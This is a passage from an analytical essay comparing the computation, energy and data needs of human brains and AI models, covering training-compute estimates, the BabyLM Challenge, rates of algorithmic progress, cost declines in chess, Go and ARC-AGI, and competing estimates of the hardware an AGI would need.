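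The Times figure is plausible given the hardware. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. To perform 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, each GPU would have to average 1.0 to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is slightly above the H100's peak at 16 bits, but newer chips are faster, and developers can train with fewer bits. The required rate per GPU is about Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. By that estimate, the training took roughly as much computation as 100,000 brains perform in three or four months.

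The gap between people and models is much wider when measured by energy. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and other equipment. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in a billion seconds, so the same energy would run 56,000 brains for that long, or about 11,000 people if we count the whole body at 100 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the training cost $490 million, or about $1 million per lifetime's worth of FLOP at the central estimate.

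The figures for models are uncertain too. For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to rely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. When a developer releases too little information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used to test whether more computation produces better scores.

"Training compute" also usually means the final run alone, without the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably used more in total, counting experiments. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and projected $9 billion for 2025. The 2024 figure is ten times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

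### Words heard and words in training text

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that an older adult has taken in about 10 billion words, or five a second for 64 years. That would mean taking in words day and night at almost twice the pace of a presentation. Cannell also describes the figure as 10 billion moments of a fifth of a second, each holding a word, a glance or some other perception. The figure makes more sense as a count of moments, both waking and sleeping, than as a count of words.

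Researchers who study children's language usually estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has probably encountered fewer than 100 million. An adult who hears 7 million words a year and reads for two hours a day at 400 words a minute takes in about 25 million a year, or 1.6 billion over 64 years, which is a sixth of Cannell's figure.

Cannell gives GPT-3's training text as 400 billion tokens, which he converts to roughly 100 billion words. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 400 billion tokens would be 300 billion words. Companies have since trained models on far more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

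| Learner | Words | Compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child by the age of 13 | up to 100 million | 1 |
| Devoted reader after 64 years | 1.6 billion | 16 times |
| Cannell's older adult | 10 billion | 100 times |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3,000 times |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion | 110,000 times |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion | 270,000 times |

These numbers measure how much text developers used, which may be more than they needed. With trillions of words available, a company has little reason to train a model on fewer. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Alex Warstadt and other language researchers started in 2023, tests how well models learn from much less text. In its main tracks, teams may train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and writing for children. The organizers then test the model's grammar and understanding, for example by checking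 whether it gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks".

Warstadt and the other organizers reported that the winning entries of 2023 scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, but this mostly didn't help. The winners' scores suggest that a child's supply of words is enough for a machine to learn a great deal of grammar. The challenge doesn't test whether a model can write software or do a 13-year-old's science homework, so the results don't show that 100 million words would be enough to learn those skills.

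The winners also used more computation to learn from fewer words, since they could go through the same text hundreds of times. In the 2024 challenge, the organizers found a strong relationship between training FLOP and a model's average score. A child hears most sentences once, so a BabyLM model trained on as many words as a child hears can still get far more practice from each of them.

Programs that learn to play games can also use more computation to make up for less experience. Cannell cites EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level from two hours of play but also worked through a huge number of imagined situations. His comparison for Go is less reliable. He estimates that a professional plays 40,000 games in ten years of training and that DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about as many to reach champion level. He counts 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each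 as 4 million positions, but they come to 400 million. At about 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total, unless the program reused many of its positions.

The gap looks smaller in image recognition. ImageNet, a standard training set for classifiers, has about a million labelled images. Cannell estimates that a person sees a billion images in 32 years, at one a second, though almost none come with a label. By 2021, a large network first trained on unlabelled images could match trained people using a tenth of ImageNet's labels, or about 100 per category, but it needed several passes through the labelled images.

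### What a count of words leaves out

People learn from much more than words. Cannell estimates that a single glance takes in about a million pixels, which compress to a tenth of a bit each, or 100,000 bits. He counts each word as 10 bits. By his count, a person's ten billion glances come to 10¹⁵ bits, a thousand times the 10¹² bits in GPT-3's training text. Cannell thinks this helps explain why language models need so much text, since they have to learn what words mean without first learning about the things the words describe.

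But a bit of vision may teach much less than a bit of text. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives thousands of nearly identical images, whereas an hour with a physics textbook could teach them ideas that took centuries to develop. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, although they receive far less sensory data than other children. They still touch things, move around and talk with people, so their success doesn't show that a child could learn from text alone. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no team that trained a model on both pictures and text beat the organizers' baseline models, but that may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to combine the two in a small model.

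Cannell argues that most text on the internet is repetitive and nearly worthless for learning, and that people don't educate themselves by reading random paragraphs from it. He suggests using a small network to pick out informative passages for a larger one. If he is right, part of the gap in words between models and people comes from how developers choose training text.

A model also ends up knowing more than a person does. If Byrnes is right that GPT-3 holds a hundred times as much general knowledge as a person, it was trained on 3,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, but only about 30 times as many for each thing it learned. The lower figure depends entirely on his guess. It also counts obscure facts as much as any other knowledge, though most users would trade them for better judgment.

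In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that people's advantage lies in figuring out tasks they don't yet know how to do, rather than in stored knowledge. He also quotes a commenter's suggestion that the brain learns from little data because it has far more synapses than it needs for the information it stores. A developer could try the same approach by training a very large network on a small amount of text, but would need more computation and memory.

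### Evolution as earlier training

Some researchers argue that evolution should count as part of a person's training, because a newborn's brain isn't a blank network. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a hundred trillion times as much as Astra's training run. Byrnes describes the view that the brain resembles a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes, and that programmers will therefore struggle to reproduce it for a long time. On this view, a child can learn language from 100 million words because most of the learning happened during evolution.

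The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much of what an adult knows. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four chemicals, so it can store at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Cannell puts the capacity of the brain's synapses at about 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as much, so genes can't specify the strength of each synapse. A 10-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 20 gigabytes, more than 25 times the size of the genome.

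Genes can pass on a design, including the types of cells, rules for connecting them, drives such as hunger and curiosity, and the rules by which synapses change. A short design can still be very hard to find. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, but researchers needed decades to work out how to write it. Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuned details of this kind, but he thinks a small team of programmers could get them right with some trial and error.

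Evolution looks more like research and development than like training, because it tried out designs and kept the ones that worked. If evolution is added to the person's total, the developers' experiments should be added to the model's, along with the work of everyone who invented the methods. Work also went into the training text. A physics textbook condenses the work of thousands of people, and both students and models can read it without repeating the experiments. For most practical questions, it is simpler to leave out what happened before either one started learning and compare a newborn with an untrained network.

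### Byrnes's puzzle

Learning takes more computation than a year of work for both people and machines, but the ratios are very different. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work, since the brain runs all the time in both cases. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calculated that the computation used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running one copy, so the training computation could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. His ratio is about 15 million times Byrnes's, and Byrnes wrote that he had no great explanation for the difference.

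Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical system, whose training would take a thousand times as much computation as Astra's. For existing models, a short calculation gives the ratio. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it. Running the finished model takes two. The computation for training on D tokens could therefore produce 3D tokens of output:

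6 × parameters × D ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3D

For Llama 3, this comes to 45 trillion tokens, which one copy would take about 28,500 years to write at 50 tokens per second. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, but over 1,000 times the engineer's 20 years.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how much text the model is trained on and how fast it works afterwards. A person learns from 20 years of experience, which they take in at the same pace as they later work. A model would need thousands of years to write as much text as it is trained on, but training can take only months because many processors handle different parts of the text at once. Most of Byrnes's puzzle therefore comes from how much data a model needs.

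Byrnes also reports, without endorsing it, the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that people have a low ratio because they die long before they have had the amount of training that suits a brain of that size. In 2022, DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla and found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of training computation by using roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. If the same rule applied to the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, its ideal training would be 2 × 10¹⁵ words or glances, which would take about 13 million years at five a second. An artificial network of the same size, trained this way, would need about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is also Karnofsky's figure.

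Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation. He doesn't believe the brain's memory is nearly as large as the argument requires. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if people needed millions more years of it. The Chinchilla rule describes one kind of artificial network, so it may not apply to the brain even roughly.

### One training run, many copies

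A developer can copy a trained model's parameters in minutes, whereas a school has to teach each engineer separately. Karnofsky notes that several hundred million copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives about 28,500 copies writing nonstop for a year.

A trained model can be copied, so its training can be spread over the work of many copies. At the central estimate for the brain, Grok 4's training used as much computation as about 16,000 years of brain activity. An engineer might learn for 20 years and then work for 40, which is half a year of learning for each year of work. If xAI used Grok 4 for only one year before replacing it, the model would have to do the work of about 32,000 engineers that year to match this ratio. A popular model could easily have that many copies running at once, though each copy may not do as much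 work as an engineer.

Copies can also learn in parallel. Cannell claims that if we understood the rest of how the brain works, we could train a brain-sized model in about a month for $1 million. His plan uses about 1,000 GPUs to run 1,000 agents at roughly the speed of a brain. Each agent would get only a month of experience, but together they would have more than 80 years of it. The plan works only if the agents can pool what they learn, as processors do when they train a single model on different parts of a text.

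Identical copies of a model also share its gaps, so if the model never learned to spot a certain kind of bug, every copy will tend to miss it. When a human engineer has the same gap, a colleague may have learned to spot the bug.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games, measures how well a system figures out something new. A player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing the game for the first time, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline, so an excellent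 result on one level can't make up for failure on many others.

This is a test of data efficiency, because each action in the game is a unit of experience. Like Chollet's definition, the score does not include computation, so a model that wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning before each move would score the same as one that made the same moves immediately.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves, which shows how much memory matters for this kind of learning. A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra took 26% more actions than the baseline on every level, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed others. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the software. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so 99.9% is the more natural figure to compare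 with a person's performance.

Neither score counts Astra's earlier training, which may have included similar games. During the test, Astra's parameters don't change, and it keeps what it learns about a game in its record of the session. Without that record, it would have to work out the game again, while a person who played it yesterday would probably remember the controls.

OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists launch graphs for nine benchmarks, which don't include ARC-AGI-3.

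## Why first versions tend to be wasteful, and how fast they improve

A developer with a poor method can often compensate by spending more on computation. A new ability therefore tends to appear first in an expensive form, at a laboratory that can afford it, and the cheap version comes later. This can happen even when engineers are careful, as long as they prefer a bad design that works today to a good one that might work in several years.

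### The argument in numbers

Suppose a mature method for some task needs N FLOP/s. An early method has only a fraction e of the mature method's efficiency, so it needs N/e. A laboratory that can run B FLOP/s succeeds when

B × e ≥ N

If N is 10¹⁵ and B is 10¹⁹, the laboratory succeeds as soon as e reaches 1/10,000. Its first working system then uses 10,000 times as much computation as the task will eventually need. Removing that waste takes a little over eight years if methods improve threefold a year, and four years if they improve tenfold a year.

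A rival with only 10¹⁷ FLOP/s has to wait for a method 100 times more efficient, which takes about four years at the slower rate. More money also makes the first version less efficient. With 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the laboratory would have succeeded about two years earlier, with a method ten times as wasteful.

All this assumes that computation can substitute for a better method, which isn't always true. On the pigeon problem, for example, even a computer a million times faster would hardly help.

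The argument also depends on methods improving in small steps. Suppose the best method needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than anyone has, and a single discovery makes it 100,000 times more efficient. The first working system then needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is a thousandth of the laboratory's budget and only ten times what the mature method needs.

### Chess

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, contained 480 custom chess chips. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion per move, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* by the chips' designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999). A leading program for home computers examined 15,000 to 20,000 per second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, so Deep Blue searched at least 10,000 times faster.

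According to Hsu, Deep Blue could have been much faster. He spent little time speeding up its chips because they were already fast enough. More work on the software could have made the whole system two to four times faster, but the team used that time to add chess knowledge. Hsu also thought that a newer manufacturing process and a new design would allow one chip to search about 30 million positions per second, more than ten times as many as a Deep Blue chip, and that a desktop computer with such a chip might beat the champion.

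But speed alone had not been enough. In 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weaknesses and won the last two easily. The team then built more chess knowledge into the chips and made it easy to adjust between games.

Later programs needed to examine far fewer positions to play as well. Fritz examined about 3.5 million per second when it drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, according to *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025), by the chess player EvilNalu in Chess Engines Diary. EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1, a recent version of the leading free chess program, on a tiny single-board computer, and cut its thinking time because it was still too strong. At the equivalent of 50 positions per second, it played at a rating of about 2,750, and at 100 per second, about 2,900. Kasparov was rated around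 2,860 in 1997.

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports a similar experiment with an older version, Stockfish 8. It reached a rating of about 2,800 with 68,000 positions per move, and nearly 3,000 with twice as many. The table assumes three minutes per move and, for Stockfish 8, uses a point between those two results.

| Program | Positions per second | Strength |
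|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Beat Kasparov |
| Fritz, 2002 | 3.5 million | Drew with Kramnik |
| Stockfish 8, 2016 | about 550 | about 2,900 |
| Stockfish 17.1, 2025 | about 100 | about 2,900 |

Deep Blue therefore examined about two million times as many positions as a 2025 program needs. The ratio is only a rough measure of waste, because programs do different amounts of work on each position and the ratings come from different lists.

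Counting instructions is a better comparison. Hsu calculated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position, which makes Deep Blue equivalent to a computer running 8 × 10¹² instructions per second. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 can play at Kasparov's level with only 68 million instructions per second, which is about 120,000 times fewer and which a home computer from 1994 could run.

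Deep Blue was much less wasteful of energy. Each custom chip drew about one watt, so all 480 used as much power as 24 human brains, not counting the 30 ordinary processors that controlled them. Specialized hardware can make a poor algorithm practical to run, and a count of operations doesn't show this.

To separate software gains from hardware gains, Hippke also compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the old version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one, so the software became about 1.5 times as efficient each year. An affordable processor became about eight times faster over the same period. The games were very short, and Hippke assumed, but did not test, that the result would hold for longer ones.

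A chess program also needs some minimum amount of computation to play well. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 rating points when Hippke first halved the number of positions it searched per move, but it lost 335 at the last halving, to about 4,300. He expected further savings on slow machines to shrink, since even the best program can't do much with so few positions.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. For its match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, it ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 used 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a new program, AlphaGo Zero, running on four TPUs in a single machine, had beaten the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to none.

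That is a twelfth as many chips less than two years later, for a much stronger player. Some of the saving may have come from newer chips, so we can't credit all of it to the algorithm.

AlphaGo's first match also shows that a developer may use more hardware than a task requires. DeepMind had a version that ran on one machine with eight GPUs and was rated close to Fan Hui. The large version won 77% of its games against this smaller one. The extra hardware gave a safer margin, which was worth having in a public match, but it makes the minimum hardware needed to beat a professional look greater than it was.

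Training Go programs took more compute before it took less. The original AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Its successors learned by playing against themselves, and one of them, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs just to generate those games. In 2019, the programmer David Wu trained KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about 50 times less compute, though some of that reduction came from techniques that only help in Go.

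### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is the original version of Chollet's benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on it in two settings. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model made six attempts at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other.

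The cost of reaching a given score then fell quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives results for two Google models released eleven months later, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* covers a third from early 2026. For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the benchmark's private puzzles.

| Solver | Score | Cost per puzzle |
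|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| People | 97% and 98% | about $5 |

The cost of scoring about 75% fell roughly 50-fold in eleven months. The cost of scoring 87.5% fell about 100-fold, if the presumed price of Deep Think is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro then did better than o3's expensive setting at a price nearly 9,000 times lower, and about a tenth of what a person costs.

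The 9,000-fold figure exaggerates the improvement in methods, because most of the $4,560 went on a small gain in score. The model could already solve three-quarters of the puzzles for $26, and the expensive setting used about 172 times as much computation to gain another 12 percentage points.

Those prices are also estimates for a model that OpenAI never sold in that form. ARC Prize has revised them twice by applying the token prices of other models. For a while it used the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which put the cheaper setting at around $200 per puzzle, as Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* (2025) reported. At 172 times that, the expensive setting would have cost more than $34,000. The model's computation was the same throughout, but the choice of list price changed how wasteful it looked by a factor of nearly eight.

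The cost of human testers is also uncertain. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says testers were paid $5 per puzzle plus $115 to $150 for attending. Data Phoenix gives $17 per puzzle, which would be right if each tester did about ten to twelve puzzles. If testers of the first version got a similar attendance fee, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost advantage would be about 30 times instead of ten.

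Small models now reach scores on ARC-AGI-1 that only the expensive setting of o3 could reach in 2024. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, at 89%, and the leading models of November 2026 at 98.5%.

### General rates of improvement

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast language models in general become more efficient to train. It estimated that the training computation needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 90% confidence interval was 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The team told CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, that its method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

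MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the training computation later developers needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this one includes gains from post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

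A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for this result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that without these models, the rate would fall to about what earlier work had found.

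According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. The two models came out within half a year of each other. Much of the elevenfold difference may be because Meta's model was further from the best methods of its day, rather than because methods improved that much in half a year.

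This is less of an objection to the selection argument. If first versions are unusually wasteful, as that argument implies, the second developer to reach the same level should find large efficiency gains quickly. MIRI's rate may describe those early gains well, but we shouldn't assume that pace will last for years. The slower rates are a better guide to progress among developers who already use good methods.

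Part of the measured progress may not come from new inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. Together, the innovations explain a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

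*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to innovations that save more compute as models grow. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. Suppose a Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM in a small training run and 100 times as efficient in a large one. A developer who switches to Transformers and then only makes them bigger will seem to gain another factor of 10 from better algorithms, even though the algorithm hasn't changed since the switch.

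Algorithmic gains that depend on scale may do little to help build a version that uses little computation, since they shrink as the amount of computation falls. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats them as weak evidence against extrapolating from past rates of progress.

### Byrnes's breakdown of the savings

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits the mixture-of-experts design with a factor of 2 or 3 of this gain. The rest of the apparent progress, in his view, came from better data, ways to handle longer texts, and fitting programs to particular chips.

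Fitting a program to the chip it runs on can make it much faster at first. Byrnes thinks a careless early version might run 20 times faster after enough work. But the speedups can't continue indefinitely, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counted some of these savings twice when he guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the figure drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If its engineers get back to 60%, the system becomes 1.5 times more efficient. An outsider who has already counted the new chips as extra computation shouldn't also count this gain. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei knows far more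 about it.

His best example is a repeat of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes offers this as one plausible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
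| Programs fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

He didn't check these factors in detail, and other combinations would also multiply to 600. But they show how several ordinary improvements, not only better algorithms, can together greatly reduce cost. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost falls 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that what researchers call "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data.

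Byrnes gives a different explanation for the fall in the computation needed to run a model. He attributes most of it to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, so the small models improve as the large ones do. He accepts the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, that running a model of fixed quality takes about a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. That estimate excludes savings from cheaper hardware. It relies on open models, which many companies can offer, so changes in profit margins distort it less.

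Distillation needs a stronger model to copy. The developer of the first system to reach a given level of ability doesn't have one, so distillation can't make that system cheap, though it can make the second and third systems cheap quite soon afterwards. The price of a fixed level of ability can therefore fall every year while the most capable models stay expensive, as Ord found with agents.

The table applies the different rates to the laboratory whose first system is 10,000 times wasteful.

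| Measure | Improvement per year | Years to remove the waste |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms since 2018, Byrnes | 1.3 times | 35 |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 1.5 times | 21 |
| Training to predict text, Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 9 |
| Running a model, *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 8 |
| Matching an earlier model, MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 |

The top row would be misleading as a forecast. If Byrnes is right that better algorithms have added little, the most likely reason is that the Transformer was already close to the best anyone could do with the available data and hardware. A method that close to its limit has no 10,000-fold waste to remove. Byrnes uses the history of language models to support the view that researchers usually get near a new method's limit quickly, instead of spending thousands of person-years on small improvements that add up to orders of magnitude.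 He calls this weak evidence because he is generalizing from one technology and hasn't checked others.

Chess seems to fit the opposite view better. Its programmers found savings for decades after Deep Blue, and many of them were small.

### First versions that were already cheap

Chess, Go and ARC-AGI-1 are not a representative sample of tasks. In each, a program can do better by searching more possibilities, so a rich developer can get a higher score by paying for more computation. They are also famous partly because the first success was so expensive. When the first solution to a task is cheap, there is no dramatic fall in cost to write about.

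Image recognition is an exception to the pattern of wasteful first versions. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest with a neural network called AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Many rivals could have afforded the same hardware, but they were using other methods.

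AlexNet was cheap enough for a university laboratory to train, but it was inefficient by later standards. OpenAI researchers found that by 2019 a developer could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less computation.

On ARC-AGI-1, specialized programs did well earlier than general models and cost less. ARC Prize notes that simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules could score up to 50% years before language models could. GPT-4o, which was far more expensive to build, scored 5% in 2024. By the time of the o3 preview, a combination of many low-cost entries to ARC Prize's public competition could score 81%, though on a different set of puzzles from o3's. People had designed those entries for ARC puzzles, while o3 was a general model that could also write essays and software.

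In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes lists inventions that could have come many years earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Each needed someone to think of it, not a bigger budget, and the first version was cheap enough to use. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies that promise very large profits.

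## Whether a first AGI could be far more efficient than the brain

If AGI is held up by a missing idea, as Bitcoin was, the first one could run on cheap hardware. If it is held up by a lack of computing power, the first one will probably be inefficient. Guesses about the hardware needed range from a 1982 desktop chip to a very large data centre, partly because people mean different things by "AGI".

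| Who | What human-level intelligence could run on | Which AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | An Intel 286 chip from 1982 | Best possible |
| Yudkowsky | A home computer from 1995 | Mature, after a century or more of work |
| Christiano | Something like a crow's brain, designed for science | Mature or best possible |
| Byrnes, 2023 | One gaming graphics card | Mature, after three years of work |
| Byrnes, 2025 | About one gaming graphics card, even for training | First |
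| Cannell | 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 agents | Early |

### The argument from evolution

The case for a very efficient AGI often starts with evolution, which shaped the brain in small steps that helped animals survive and reproduce. Very little human evolution has happened since people began to do science, let alone write software, so the brain is unlikely to be the best possible machine for those jobs. A designer who aimed at them directly might do far better. Yudkowsky holds a strong version of this view and, according to Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*, regards human brains as "comically inefficient".

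Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes an exchange in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far improved algorithms could go on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run at human speed on an old 286 computer, perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human engineers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether coming close would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

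A home computer of 1995 performed about 10⁸ operations per second, a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Hippke's measurements indicate that a machine of about that age could play chess at Kasparov's level with modern software. Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that the whole range of human intellectual work may need only about as much computation as championship chess.

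One objection to running an AGI on a 286 is that the chip couldn't keep up with a camera. A modest video feed of 640 by 480 pixels, 30 times a second, delivers 9.2 million pixels per second. A 286 ran at roughly 10 million cycles per second and took at least two cycles to add two numbers, so it couldn't do even one addition per pixel. This counts against a claim about human-level abilities in general, but an AGI that worked only with text wouldn't need a camera. If the feed were reduced to 100 by 100 pixels, ten times a second, the chip would have time for about 50 additions per pixel.

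Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to do human-level work with so little stored knowledge. The chip is also probably too slow to make up for the shortage by rederiving knowledge as needed. Byrnes estimates that Kim Peek memorized 3 gigabytes of text, nearly 200 times what a 286 can address. Peek's memory was exceptional, but 16 megabytes is also only about a six-hundredth of Byrnes's original limit for an ordinary adult.

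Byrnes knows of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's claims. Even if both are right, neither applies to the first AGI, because one is about a program written by a superintelligence and the other allows for at least a century of improvements.

Paul Christiano made a related point in 2018, with better evidence. A program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any person at chess, which people once thought took most of a person's intelligence to play well. Byrnes roughly checked this by comparing a strong chess network, which he thinks has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honeybee, which has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. The parameter count understates the network's computation, because a network of this type reuses most of its parameters on every square of the board. But Stockfish also supports Christiano's point. It needs about 68 million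 instructions per second to match Kasparov, while a billion synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 impulses per second would handle 100 million to a billion impulses per second.

Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both. A raven, a close relative of the crow, has about 2 billion neurons, roughly a fortieth of a person's. If computation scales with neurons, a mind that size would need about a fortieth of the human brain's computation. That is a large reduction, but far smaller than Yudkowsky's factor of ten million.

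### One gaming card after three years

Byrnes's 2023 estimate rests on his low figures for the brain's own computation and storage, which one gaming graphics card can roughly match. It doesn't depend on evolution having done a poor job. When people propose other designs for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or has a better method. He guesses that leaving out jobs an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, would save only about a factor of two.

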